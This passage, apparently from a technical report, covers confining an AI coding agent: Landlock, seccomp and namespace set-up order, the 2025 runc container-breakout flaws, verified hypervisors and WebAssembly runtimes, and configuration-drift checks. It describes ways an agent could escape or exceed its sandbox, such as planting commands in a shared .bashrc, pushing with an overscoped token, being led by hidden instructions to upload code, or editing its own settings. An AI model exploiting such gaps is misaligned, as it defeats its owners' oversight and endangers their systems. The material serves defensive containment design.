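Suppose a Landlock rule allows writing below `/srv/project`, and the runtime makes that directory appear at `/work`. If the runtime uses a bind mount, which shows the same files in a second place, the rule also applies at `/work`. The runtime can instead use OverlayFS, which merges an unchanged lower directory with an upper one that receives all modifications. Salaün explains that Landlock treats the merged directory as separate from both, so the rule has no effect at `/work` and the agent cannot write there. The Landlock rule is the same in both cases, so reading it alone does not show whether the agent can write to `/work`.

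What a policy enforces also depends on the kernel version. Landlock treats writing to a file and truncating it (cutting off its contents) as separate rights, and the first two versions of its interface could not restrict truncation. On a kernel with one of those versions, an agent could empty a file that the Landlock rules only let it read, unless the file's permissions or a read-only mount prevented this. Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program checks which restrictions the kernel supports and applies only those. This gives users some protection on every machine, but the same policy file can then enforce different restrictions on different kernels. Sandlock refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which is less convenient but preferable for anyone who wants to prove properties of the policy.

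A process without any Linux capabilities can normally still create a user namespace, and it then holds all of them inside that namespace. This gives the process access to kernel code that ordinary programs cannot reach, though it doesn't let the process override permissions on the host's files. Version 12 of Landlock's interface can restrict both the use of Linux capabilities and the creation of namespaces, and Salaün warns that restricting only one of the two leaves a gap.

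### The order of set-up

The runtime also has to apply the mechanisms in a workable order. For the coding agent, it might proceed as follows:

1. Create the namespaces.
2. Set up the mounts and make the sandbox's directory tree the root of the file system.
3. Close any files the agent should not inherit, switch to an ordinary user, and give up all Linux capabilities.
4. Set `no_new_privs`, a flag that prevents a process from gaining privileges by executing another program.
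5. Apply the Landlock rules.
6. Install the seccomp filter.
7. Start the agent.

Step 2 has to come before step 5 because a process under Landlock's file restrictions cannot change its mounts. Step 4 has to come before steps 5 and 6 because the kernel does not let an unprivileged process install either kind of restriction without the flag. If step 6 came before step 5, the filter would have to permit the system calls that set up Landlock, and the agent could then use them too. Permitting those calls would do no harm, but permitting `mount` for step 2 would be more worrying.

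The agent must not run before the last restriction is in place. Before version 8 of its interface, Landlock restricted only the thread that enabled it and that thread's future children, so other threads already running stayed unrestricted. Sandlock creates the sandboxed process early but makes it wait until the supervisor is ready before running any untrusted code.

### When runc did not apply what the file declared

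Docker and many other tools start containers with a program called runc. Its configuration file includes the container's mounts, namespaces and Linux capabilities. It also lists "masked paths", which are files the container should not be able to read. Most of them are in `/proc`, where Linux presents kernel data and settings as files. Some of these settings affect the whole host.

On 5 November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three serious flaws in runc:

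- **Masked paths.** runc could leave a masked file readable, or give the container write access to a setting of the host's kernel.
- **The container's console.** A similar error in the set-up of the console could also expose such a setting.
- **runc's own writes to `/proc`.** The SELinux or AppArmor label for the container might never take effect, and other values that runc wrote could end up in the wrong place.

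Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) lists the same three flaws and attributes the last to an incomplete fix for an earlier one. All three could let a program break out of its container. An attacker had to influence the container's mounts to exploit them, for example through an untrusted image or a Dockerfile, the script from which Docker builds an image. A coding agent that builds images from freshly downloaded repositories would be exposed to such an attack.

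The provisioning claim failed, because the restriction could be missing from the running container even if the configuration file was correct. A linter or solver that examined the file would have found no error in it, and the kernel correctly enforced the state that runc had given it.

Two details of the advisory affect how one might prove that claim. In one variant of the first flaw, runc ignored an error while masking a file and started the container anyway, where a runtime that fails safely would have stopped. The fix for the earlier label flaw checked only that runc was writing to the right kind of file, not that it was writing to the right file.

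Sarai also lists which other protections help against each flaw:

| Protection | Masked paths | Console | Writes to `/proc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace that leaves out the host's root user | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
| Non-root user inside the container | Helps | Helps | Not listed |
| runc itself runs without root privileges | Not listed | Not listed | Blocks most cases |
| Usual AppArmor profile | Helps, unless combined with the third flaw | Does not help | Does not help against the full version |
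| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Helps, unless combined with the third flaw | Does not help against the full version |

Before the fix, two containers with the same masked paths could differ in safety because of a user-namespace setting elsewhere in the configuration file. The third flaw could also remove the protection of AppArmor and SELinux, so they were not independent second barriers.

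runc's developers fixed the flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Two other runtimes, youki and crun, appeared to have similar ones, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the task and not only in runc's code. The developers of LXC, another container system, regard any container without a user namespace as insecure in principle and do not count such escapes as security bugs.

### Formal models of parts of Linux

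Seccomp filters are short programs without loops, so they are well suited to formal proof. Jitk, a research system from 2014, translates them into machine code with a compiler proved correct in the theorem prover Coq. The proof shows that the filter runs as written, but it doesn't cover what the permitted system calls then do. Linux itself uses a different, unverified translator.

The kernel can also run programs in a richer language, eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. The eBPF verifier first checks that each program is safe to run. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that nobody had yet comprehensively investigated whether this verifier is sound, and called the task a huge undertaking because the verifier supports so many features. The many changes to its code in every kernel release make the task harder. Researchers had proved some parts correct, such as the method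 for tracking which values a number can take and the translation into machine code. A complete proof is possible for a much smaller system. *Femto-Containers* (2022) describes a verified interpreter and checker for eBPF programs on microcontrollers, with about 500 lines of C code. Both kinds of proof concern the safety of the kernel or device, so an eBPF program can be safe to run and still let through the wrong network traffic.

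SibylFS (2015) specifies which results file-system calls such as `open` and `rename` may return on several operating systems, including Linux. It works as a test oracle, checking whether the specification allows the calls and results recorded from a real file system. SELinux has tools that search a policy for chains of permissions through which information could flow from one label to another, but their results depend on the kernel enforcing the policy. The Linux kernel memory model, published in 2018, defines which values kernel code on one processor can read from memory that code on another is writing. It doesn't cover users or permissions, but a proof about the kernel's C code on a modern computer would need something like it.

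Researchers have modelled user identities for longer. One group read the source code of Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD to compare the system calls that change user IDs, which programmers often misunderstand. It also developed a way to build a state machine of these calls automatically. Others modelled grsecurity, a security extension for Linux, and looked for weaknesses in the policies of real servers with a model checker, which searches a model's possible states.

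PrivAnalyzer includes a model checker, ROSA, that covers users, groups, files, directories, sockets and Linux capabilities together. One of its examples asks whether a hijacked program can read a file that belongs to user 40 and that its permissions let nobody read. The program runs as someone else. It may open a file, change its own user ID, change a file's owner, and change a file's permissions, each once and in any order. None of these calls is enough alone, but on Linux three of them are:

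`become user 40 → make the file readable → open it`

ROSA finds such sequences by trying the calls in every order. Criswell and colleagues assume an attacker can run any code inside the program and choose any arguments, but can use only the system calls the original program uses. They found that the password utilities `passwd` and `su` held dangerous privileges for at least 88% of their running time, and that some restructuring reduced this to 4% or less.

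If ROSA finds no attack, none exists within its model for the given objects and number of calls. The model includes only some system calls, and its objects do not include mounts or namespaces, so the coding agent's owners could not use it to check whether `/usr` is read-only. A brief search in October 2026 found no formal model of Landlock, namespaces or mounts.

### Comparing a real kernel with a policy model

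Efremov and Shchepetkov (2020), in *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module*, describe work in progress that connects a complete security policy to a real Linux kernel. The policy belongs to Astra Linux Special Edition, a certified distribution, and fills about 300 pages. Its formal version, in a language called Event-B, has 65 state variables, 80 kinds of event and 260 invariants, which are conditions that every event must preserve. One of them says that untrusted processes cannot modify trusted files:

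`if process p has write access to file f, then integrity(f) ≤ integrity(p)`

The policy model deals in simple events such as "create a file", whereas one system call may do several things. Efremov and Shchepetkov therefore wrote a second model, in which each system call is a sequence of events. Creating a new file with `open`, for instance, takes eight:

`start → check directory → get directory access → create → grant permission → check file → get file access → finish`

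A proof shows that the second model refines the first, so every sequence it allows satisfies the 260 invariants. To compare it with the kernel, they record the kernel's state, run a large set of test programs, and log each system call with its result. They then replay the calls in the model:

| Model | Kernel | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| allows | allows | agreement |
| denies | denies | agreement |
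| allows | denies | accepted |
| denies | allows | error |

They accept the third case because the model leaves out ordinary file permissions and memory shortages, either of which can make the kernel refuse a call. This is reasonable for security, since an unexpected refusal exposes nothing. But because the model omits ordinary file permissions, the comparison would not detect a kernel that mistakenly ignored them.

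Formalising the policy took four years, and the second model covered only some cases of `open`. Efremov and Shchepetkov expect that a model of all system calls would be several times larger than the policy model. The tests executed more than 80% of the lines in the security module, but a fault could still depend on a combination of settings that no test produced.

### What a sufficient model would need

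A model would need four things to support a theorem about the coding agent's sandbox, and each existing model has some of them.

A model of the whole protection state would record each process's namespaces, user and group IDs, Linux capabilities, seccomp filters, Landlock layers, security label, control group and open files. It would also record the system's mount tables and every file's owner, permissions and label. Without the open files, it would omit a host file that the runtime had passed to a process by accident.

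**The effect of each system call.** The notation `s —p:c→ s′` means that process *p* can make call *c* in state *s* and leave the system in state *s′*. The model would have to define this relation for every call the agent can make. A call that the seccomp filter always blocks needs no further description, so a strict filter makes both the sandbox and the proof smaller.

The model must define the adversary. The safest assumption is that every process in the sandbox is hostile and can make any system calls, in any order and with any arguments. The model must also specify what the adversary controls outside the sandbox and whether it can act during set-up.

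The strongest evidence that real kernels agree with the model would be a refinement proof like seL4's. The alternative is large-scale testing with randomly generated states and calls, as AWS does for Cedar. SibylFS and the Astra Linux project show that single parts of the kernel can feasibly be compared with a model. Tests would have to concentrate on combinations of mechanisms, such as a Landlock rule on an OverlayFS mount inside a user namespace, because each mechanism's own tests are unlikely to cover them.

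File paths cause many of the complications, since their meaning depends on mounts, links and timing. FreeBSD's sandboxing mechanism, Capsicum, avoids these complications. Once a process enters Capsicum's restricted mode, it can no longer use paths, so it can access only files it already has open or receives from other processes. This is much closer to seL4, but Linux programs are written to open files by name.

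### The theorem for a container runtime

With such a model, the provisioning claim for a runtime would be

```
{ the host is in a valid state, and the adversary controls only the processes in A }
    start_container(spec)
{ nothing in the container has started, or the state conforms to spec }
```

The first half of the last line describes a safe failure. Unlike the seL4 theorem, this one could not assume that the set-up program runs alone, because a container runtime shares the machine with other processes, some of which may belong to the attacker. The triple would therefore have to hold even if the processes in *A* act between any two steps of the runtime. For every step, the proof would have to show that nothing in *A* can make the step's precondition false before it runs.

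Before runc can mask a file safely, the paths it uses must lead to the objects it expects. In the old version, they did when nothing interfered, so ordinary tests passed, but another process could change where the paths led during set-up. An attempt to prove the masking step correct would have failed on this condition if the model represented links and concurrent changes. In a simpler model, the proof might have succeeded despite the flaw.

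The second part of the theorem concerns what happens afterwards:

```
if   s conforms to spec
and  processes in the container make any system calls that lead from s to s′
then s′ conforms to spec, and they gained only access that spec permits
```

The proof would use induction over the calls, as on seL4. Several Linux mechanisms suit this well because a process can tighten them but not loosen them. A new Landlock layer can only remove access. If a process has several seccomp filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. A process can drop Linux capabilities from its permitted set but not add them.

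The difficult cases are the calls that can add authority:

- Executing a program that runs with its owner's privileges would do so, but `no_new_privs` prevents it.
- Creating a user namespace does so unless a filter or Landlock rule forbids it.
- A process outside the sandbox can send the agent an open file over a local socket. The file keeps the access it was opened with, so the theorem needs an assumption about every outside process that the agent can talk to.

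The theorem would cover `/work` and the list of reachable network addresses. The restriction to GET requests depends on the proxy, and the token's scope depends on the code host, so each would still need its own argument.

### Cost, kernel changes and hardware

Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, whereas the seL4 proofs cover a very small kernel, so a refinement proof for all of Linux is unrealistic for now. A model of the parts a sandbox uses, supported by tests, looks more achievable. Language models could reduce the effort the proofs take, as they did for the tool gate Tether. They would not settle whether the kernel model's description of `mount` matches what Linux does, since a theorem prover cannot check that.

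The kernel would also keep changing after the model was written. Salaün's documentation covered ten versions of Landlock's interface in June 2026 and twelve by October, and the additions included the rules for namespaces and Linux capabilities. Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that a program asks it to handle, so that a kernel update cannot break existing applications. An old sandbox therefore still allows any kind of action that Landlock becomes able to restrict later. A seccomp filter that lists the permitted calls, by contrast, refuses every call that a new kernel adds. Each theorem would have to specify the kernel versions it covers, and the runtime could refuse to start on any other.

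Runtimes change too. The runc fix took more than 20 patches and altered the program deeply. In Sarai's most extreme stress test, an early version of the fix made about 3% of certain file operations fail, because runc misclassified heavy activity on the machine as an attack. Any proof about runc would have needed substantial repairs while users were waiting for an urgent update.

The hardware assumptions would resemble those for seL4. A model of permissions would not cover timing channels either, and Wang and Zheng exclude them from Sandlock's claims.

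They also exclude kernel vulnerabilities, which is a much larger assumption on Linux than on seL4. If a programming error in any system call lets the agent overwrite kernel memory, the agent can change its own user ID or remove its own filter, and no rule in the protection state will stop it. seL4's refinement proof rules out such errors in the code it covers, whereas conformance tests can find only some of them. The seccomp filter reduces the exposure by making less of the kernel reachable, but the system calls it allows still run in the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Filters produced with Zhan and colleagues' method protected each program from about 71 known vulnerabilities on average.

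## Virtual machines and WebAssembly: runtimes with smaller models

One can put the agent behind a narrower interface than Linux and verify the code that implements that interface, which avoids having to model all of Linux. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is a program that runs VMs and isolates them from each other. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A runtime executes these programs inside a restricted region of memory.

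A coding agent in a VM still makes Linux system calls, but the VM's own kernel handles them. The hypervisor mainly manages memory, processors and devices, not paths, user IDs or mounts, so it handles far fewer kinds of request than the kernel does.

### SeKVM: a verified core for Linux's hypervisor

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and the two together have more than two million lines of code. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split this code into two parts and call the result SeKVM. KCore, with about 3,800 lines of C and assembly, runs at a higher privilege level and controls which memory each VM can reach. KServ contains everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, and does the more complicated work, such as scheduling and simulating devices. The security proof holds however KServ behaves, so nobody has to verify KServ.

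KCore offers 20 hypercalls (requests to a hypervisor) and 5 handlers for faults, such as an access to missing memory. It records an owner for every page of physical memory. Leaving aside pages that a VM shares on purpose, the proof maintains this invariant:

`if the page tables of p map a page, then p owns that page`

Each page has at most one owner, so no two VMs can reach the same private page.

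The team proved in the theorem prover Coq that KCore's code refines a specification of its behaviour. They then proved that under this specification, a VM's private data cannot influence what KServ or another VM observes, and neither can alter that data. The method compares two runs, as in the information-flow proof for seL4. VMs also release some data deliberately, such as encrypted data sent to a disk. The proof replaces this data with arbitrary values that do not depend on the sender, so any remaining difference between the runs is a leak.

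Ordinary refinement can miss a leak on a machine with several processors. Suppose physical page 20 is free and page 21 holds another VM's secrets. A faulty hypervisor gives the agent's VM page 20 in two steps:

```
guest page 7 → physical page 21    (for a moment)
guest page 7 → physical page 20    (final)
```

Between the two steps, a lock prevents other hypervisor code from accessing the page table, but the hardware reads the table without taking the lock. A program running in the agent's VM on another processor could therefore read page 21 before the second step. Earlier refinement methods treat the two steps as one and accept the code because the final table is correct. Li and colleagues developed a stricter form of refinement that preserves every intermediate change another processor could observe, and it rejects this code.

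Most of the bugs appeared during the second proof, which means that in those cases the code had correctly implemented an insecure specification. In one case, KServ gave a VM a large page made up of 512 ordinary pages, and KCore checked the owner of only the first, so KServ could gain access to VM memory.

Changing KVM took one person-year, and the proof took another two. Basic hypervisor operations became 17% to 28% slower, but Li and colleagues report only modest overhead for real applications. They assume that the compiler, Coq and their hardware model are correct, and they exclude side channels. They also did not formally connect the proofs about C code with those about assembly. The code and proofs are public, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*. That summary covers a follow-up paper on Arm processors with relaxed memory, where one processor's memory accesses can appear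 to others in a different order.

### Which data the theorem protects

SeKVM's theorem protects each VM's data from other VMs and from KServ. The coding agent's owners mostly need protection from the VM that contains the agent. The theorem covers their other work if it runs in separate VMs, but not if they keep it as ordinary files on the host.

KServ simulates the devices that the agent's VM uses. A malformed disk request could exploit an error in the simulation code and give the agent control of KServ, including the host's Linux kernel. The theorem would still be true, since it assumes that KServ is hostile, but the agent could then read and change the host's own files and bypass a proxy running on the host. The theorem also does not rule out a VM revealing its own data, so hidden instructions could still make the agent upload its source code.

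### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has divided its hypervisor in a similar way. Mulligan (2025) announced the *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a small Rust component that sits beneath the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the memory tables of all VMs. The rest of the hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves VMs, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a VM's state. InfoQ (2026) reported that servers with the engine, which use AWS's Graviton5 processor, became generally available in June 2026.

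Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* outlines the 330,000-line Isabelle/HOL proof. The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust whose meaning they defined formally. Each operation has a contract in separation logic. Unlike the theorem about seL4's initialiser, these contracts also require the operation to finish. One contract covers a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running. The engine must return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged.

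Another proof connects these contracts to a simpler specification in which each hypercall is a single step. AWS proved confidentiality and integrity for that specification. Among other things, the engine must erase a VM's memory before another VM can use it.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness "for all operations", but in a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues give a narrower list: the core hypercalls for managing VMs, power management, utility hypercalls and some of the fault handling. The virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, remain to be verified. Device management is an important gap because devices can have direct memory access.

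In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but AWS has verified only parts of the isolation engine and none of the larger hypervisor above it. If the engine is correct, errors in the larger hypervisor cannot expose a VM's private data. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Unless third parties have inspected them, customers depend on AWS's account of what the theorems state.

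According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' VMs never share the caches closest to a processor core. This protection against side channels is a design rule, not one of the announced theorems.

The guarantee applies between whole VMs. If the owners run ten agents in ten containers on one Graviton5 VM, Linux's complicated sandbox mechanisms, not the engine, separate the agents from each other.

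### Firecracker and gVisor

Firecracker is an open-source program from Amazon that creates small VMs for services such as AWS Lambda. A VM starts in about 150 milliseconds, so the owners could give every agent task a fresh one. Firecracker simulates the VM's devices and, as AWS explains, uses Linux's KVM to run the VM itself.

Its developers check parts of it with Kani, a model checker for Rust. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works. A developer writes a proof harness, a short program that calls the code under test with unspecified values. Kani translates the harness and the code into logic and searches for any values within the harness's limits that cause a failure, such as a crash or an invalid memory access. Developers have to add contracts to prove what a function computes or to cover loops of any length.

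Kani (2022), a post on the tool's project site, applies the tool to Firecracker's simulated disk. The harness checks that the code obeys one rule of virtio, the standard VMs use to communicate with such devices, even if the VM sends malicious requests. Kani (2023) reports 27 harnesses for the virtio code and the limiter that controls how much disk and network traffic a VM may generate. They took about 15 minutes to run and, according to *Kani*, still run on every change to the code.

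These checks target the kind of error that SeKVM's theorem does not rule out, because device code is one way a VM can reach its host. However, they cover only selected properties of selected functions, so they do not prove that a VM cannot escape. Such a proof would also have to cover KVM and the host's kernel.

gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, narrows the interface in another way. It does not start a complete guest operating system. An ordinary process called the Sentry, written mostly in the memory-safe language Go, answers most of the container's system calls itself and needs a much smaller set of calls from the host's kernel. A bug in a rarely used part of Linux is therefore harder for the agent to reach. But there appears to be no published isolation proof for gVisor comparable to SeKVM's, so the Sentry belongs to the trusted computing base. Anyone who wanted to prove which files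 the agent can open would also still have to model Linux's file calls, because the Sentry offers them to the container.

### What WebAssembly's semantics guarantees

WebAssembly's standard defines formally what each instruction does. In the simplest case, a program, called a module, has one memory, which is a row of bytes numbered from zero. If the memory has 65,536 bytes, the rule for reading four bytes at address *a* is:

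```
a + 4 ≤ 65536:    the result is bytes a to a + 3
a + 4 > 65536:    the program stops with an error
```

A WebAssembly module cannot address anything outside its own memory. The standard also has typing rules, and a runtime checks each module against them before starting it. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL* describes how researchers formalised the language in Isabelle, found errors while doing so, and proved the type system sound. Soundness means that a module that passes the check can never reach a state for which the standard has no rule.

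This result concerns the standard, and a runtime can still implement the standard incorrectly. For example, a compiler that omits one bounds check would let a module read the runtime's memory. Other projects address this with verified compilers and interpreters, or with tools that check the compiled code.

Even with a perfect compiler, the files and hosts a module can use depend on the runtime. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file, so a module has to call functions that the runtime provides. Many runtimes provide those of the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). Suppose a module writes the path `/home/dev/notes.txt` into its own memory and calls the function that deletes a file. If the runtime accepts the path, the developer's notes are deleted, even though every memory access obeys the rule above.

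### WaVe: verifying the calls that reach the host

Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, in *WaVe*, verified a runtime's side of these calls. WaVe implements the 45 functions of WASI, along with some for networking, in about 7,300 lines of Rust. An automatic verifier checks three properties of every call:

- It reads and writes only the module's own memory.
- It accesses only files inside the directory assigned to the module.
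- It creates only permitted kinds of network connection, to addresses on a list that the module cannot change.

A bug in another runtime, Wasmer, shows why it helps to check every call automatically. When a module tried to delete a directory, Wasmer checked the path and translated it into a safe one, but then passed the original path to the operating system, so a module could delete directories outside its own. Eight other functions in Wasmer handled paths correctly.

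In simplified form, WaVe's version has these steps:

```
host_path = translate_path(path)     afterwards: host_path is inside the sandbox
unlinkat(host_path)                  required: host_path is inside the sandbox
```

The verifier checks that `translate_path` guarantees the condition on the first line, including when the path contains links, and that this condition satisfies the requirement on the second. If a programmer passed `path` to `unlinkat` by mistake, the verifier would find no such guarantee and reject the code.

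Verifying WaVe did not require a full model of Linux. The description of the `read` call, for instance, states only which memory the call may write and which file it may read. The descriptions of all the system calls take 567 lines, and the security policy takes 43. People have to trust both, as well as the verifier and the operating system. Testing the descriptions with random calls revealed no errors. WaVe's speed was comparable to that of Wasmtime, a runtime used in production.

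The proof takes the directory and the address list as given. If someone gave the module the developer's whole home directory, WaVe would correctly confine the module to that directory. Johnson and colleagues also assume that the directory contains no special files, such as `/proc/self/mem`, through which a program can change its own memory. The file property does not distinguish reading from writing, so it cannot express "read the system libraries but write only in `/work`". The network property does not cover HTTP methods, so the GET rule would still need a proxy.

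Other WASI runtimes rely on testing. *WASIT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares implementations to find calls on which they disagree. This can reveal a bug like Wasmer's if the tests include a path that triggers it, but it misses errors that all the implementations share.

### Why an isolated machine can still violate the policy

Amazon Science describes the Nitro Isolation Engine as a separation kernel, a minimal component that enforces isolation but does not decide what to isolate. Whoever makes that decision can get it wrong.

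Suppose the coding agent runs in a VM under a hypervisor with no errors at all. For convenience, a developer shares their home directory with the VM and makes it writable. They also give the agent a token that can write to every repository in the company. The agent can then do two things that the owners wanted to forbid:

- It adds a command to `.bashrc` in the shared folder. The host runs this command the next time the developer opens a terminal.
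- It pushes a change to the repository `payroll`.

Neither action breaks the VM's isolation. The VM performs the first by sending a request to a file-sharing device that the developer attached, and the second by sending network packets. SeKVM's proof explicitly permits a VM to share memory pages with the host for such purposes.

To conclude that the agent's effects outside the VM stay within the policy, the owners need all of the following:

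```
the VM affects the outside only through the channels attached to it
∧ the shared folder contains only /work
∧ the network device leads only to the proxy
∧ the proxy forwards only permitted GET requests to the code host
∧ the token can only read shop
```

An isolation theorem can establish at most the first line. The next two depend on the VM's configuration, the fourth on the proxy and its rules, and the last on the code host. Keeping the token in a credential proxy would not correct the token's scope.

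A VM makes the configuration easier to check because there are only a few channels to examine. It also changes which component enforces each rule. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel can undo that kernel's read-only restriction on `/usr`. But if the owners put `/usr` on a virtual disk and the hypervisor's device code blocks writes to it, taking over the guest's kernel is not enough to change the disk's contents.

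The policy itself may still be too weak. If the agent may write in `/work`, it can change a build script there. If a developer later runs that script on the host, the agent's code runs with the developer's permissions. The owners could avoid this by building the project only inside the VM.

### Choosing a runtime for the coding agent

| | Interface in the model | What is proved | What remains trusted | Ordinary developer tools |
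|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SeKVM** | 20 hypercalls and 5 fault handlers | Other VMs and KServ cannot read or alter a VM's private data | Compiler, hardware; KServ too, if the host's own files matter | Run in a Linux VM with an adapted device driver |
| **Nitro Isolation Engine** | Core VM hypercalls and some fault handling | Correct results, and confidentiality and integrity between VMs | Compiler, hardware, unverified parts of the engine | Run if they support Arm processors |
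| **Firecracker** | Selected functions in the device code and traffic limiter | Selected properties of those functions | The rest of Firecracker, KVM and the host's kernel | Run in a Linux VM |
| **gVisor** | Apparently none | Apparently nothing comparable | The Sentry and the host's kernel | Most run unchanged |
| **WaVe** | WASI and networking calls | Memory, file and network isolation | 610 lines of policy and system-call descriptions, verifier, WebAssembly compiler, operating system | Only programs compiled for WebAssembly |

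WaVe's properties come closest to the coding agent's policy, because they are stated in terms of files and network addresses. But a coding agent needs a shell, `git` and compilers, which start other programs. WASI has no call for starting a program, and WaVe allows only one thread per sandbox. A VM runs these tools with few or no changes, but its isolation theorem covers only memory and processor state, so the owners have to establish the rules about files and hosts separately.

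A developer could use both a VM and WaVe. The shell and compilers would run in the VM, while a small tool that has to run outside it, such as one that reads the agent's test reports, could run in WaVe with only the reports folder assigned to it. If a malicious report from the agent took control of this tool, the tool still could not open the developer's other files.

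## Checking that the running system still matches

A developer can attach another folder to a virtual machine long after the machine's owners checked the first one. Ordinary servers have nothing like seL4's authority confinement theorem, so their owners have to keep comparing the running system with its specification.

### How a conforming system changes

Engineers often change a cloud system without editing its specification. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan et al., 2025) explains why, based on interviews with a major cloud provider. During an outage, engineers use whatever tool is fastest. When tuning performance, they can change a value with one click in a web console, whereas Terraform requires an edit and a deployment for every trial. They also switch on extra logging to debug a live system. These changes are legitimate, but they become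 drift if nobody copies them into the Terraform files.

The coding agent's sandbox can drift from its policy even if its owners never edit its settings. An image name such as `agent:latest` can point to different contents after an update, and the code host can expand what "read repository contents" covers. If the owners issue a new token each month and never revoke the old ones, twelve tokens will work after a year. Any permissions left over from finished tasks will work too. The agent may also change its own settings if they are in a file under `/work` that the agent program does not protect.

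A run can also start on the wrong machine. For example, a scheduler might send the job to a test machine that has no proxy, even though the owners set up the intended machine correctly.

### Comparing the two states

A check before each run could have five steps:

1. **Read the deployed state.** A checking program asks the kernel which mounts the agent's process has, the proxy which rules it has loaded, and the code host which tokens are valid. It runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter the answers.
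2. **Normalise it.** The checker replaces addresses and process numbers with names from the specification, sorts lists whose order has no meaning, and fills in defaults. For example, an OpenShell rule without an `enforcement` line becomes a rule that only logs violations.
3. **Compare in both directions.** The checker lists what the deployed state lacks and what it has in addition.
4. **Classify each difference.** The difference may let the agent do more than the specification allows, or less, or have no effect on its access.
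5. **Repair or stop.** If the agent can do more, the checker stops it before repairing anything. It then reads the state again to confirm that the repair worked.

For the coding agent, the result might be:

| Setting | Specification | Deployed state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable folders | `/work` | `/work` | None |
| Readable folders | `/usr`, `/lib` | `/usr` | Restore `/lib` |
| Hosts | `code.example.com` | `code.example.com`, `files.example.net` | Stop the agent and remove the extra host |
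| Tokens | One, read-only | One read-only, one that can write | Stop the agent and revoke the extra token |
| Process number | Not specified | 4183 | None |

The missing folder is the easiest difference to notice because programs that need it fail, while the extra host and token cause no failures. A checker that only confirmed each entry in the specification would find the missing folder but miss the extra host and token. Restrictions have the opposite effect on access, so a missing `forbid` rule widens it and an extra one narrows it. Besides comparing the two lists of settings, the checker therefore has to compare what the two states permit, as Zelkova does for AWS policies.

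Extra objects are especially hard to find in a cloud. Terraform's `plan` can detect changes to the objects it manages, but Yang and colleagues point out that it cannot discover a server that someone created by hand. The cloud has no central list of everything in an account, so a complete search has to query every service in every region. Some commercial tools do this continuously, but their requests can exceed the provider's limits, and their results lag behind the real state.

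Fixing a difference does not undo its effects. If the extra token worked for a week, the owners need the code host's logs to find out whether anyone used it.

### When the result goes out of date

Suppose the check passes at 10:00, an engineer adds a host at 10:02, and the agent starts at 10:05. The agent then runs with access that the check had ruled out. A change can also happen during the check, because the checker reads settings one at a time. Someone could widen the token's scope after the checker has read it but before it reads the proxy's settings.

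Periodic checks also miss short changes. If the owners check once an hour, they will miss about five out of six changes that last ten minutes and start at random times.

The program that starts the agent can leave less time for changes after the check by running the check itself right before the agent starts. To rule out changes completely, the owners have to block them until the run ends. OpenShell blocks changes to file and process settings but not to network rules, where every change could trigger a new check instead. Cloud audit logs make such checks possible for cloud resources because they record changes from all tools, though events can arrive late or out of order.

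### NSync: writing outside changes back into the code

Reapplying the specification removes drift, but it also removes the repair that an engineer made during last night's outage. Yang and colleagues therefore built NSync, an AI system that updates the Terraform code to match the cloud. It starts from the audit log:

1. NSync discards calls that only read data and repeated attempts at the same change.
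2. A language model labels each remaining call as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment, and identifies the object. Simple keyword rules would fail here. For example, `CreateTags` updates an existing object.
3. Fixed rules reduce the list to lasting changes. If someone created a server and later deleted it, neither call requires a change to the code.
4. An AI agent edits the Terraform files. A tool called `drift_report` tells it which objects still differ, and another tool makes it review its own edits. The agent never applies the new code to the live system.
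5. After a success, the agent can save what it has learned about the project for next time.

The team tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They counted a patch as correct if it left Terraform nothing to do except take over objects created outside it. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of three attempts |
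|---|---|---|
| **Agent with general tools** | 49% | 71% |
| **NSync without saved lessons** | 76% | 95% |
| **NSync** | 80% | 97% |

On one project, removing `drift_report` cut the three-attempt figure from 98% to 60%. The single-attempt figure matters more to anyone who wants to accept patches automatically, because one patch in five was wrong.

A patch that is correct by the study's measure can still be dangerous, because NSync treats every change it detects as one that belongs in the code. Yang and colleagues leave for future work the question of which changes to revert. Suppose an attacker adds a firewall rule that lets their own server in. NSync would write the rule into the Terraform files, and `plan` would no longer report a difference. If an engineer later deleted the rule by hand, Terraform would restore it. The general-purpose agent sometimes concluded that it should undo the outside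 change by applying the old code. The study counts this as a mistake, but it would be the right response to the attacker's rule.

NSync's filtering also removes information that a security reviewer would want. It treats details of the user's account as noise, although they may show who made a change. It also drops objects that no longer exist, such as an administrator account that somebody created, used and deleted within ten minutes.

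The owners should therefore keep the full log and match each change to an approved request before they accept a patch. They could also compare the new code with a fixed maximum policy, as OpenShell's draft prover does.

### Linters and probes for agent settings

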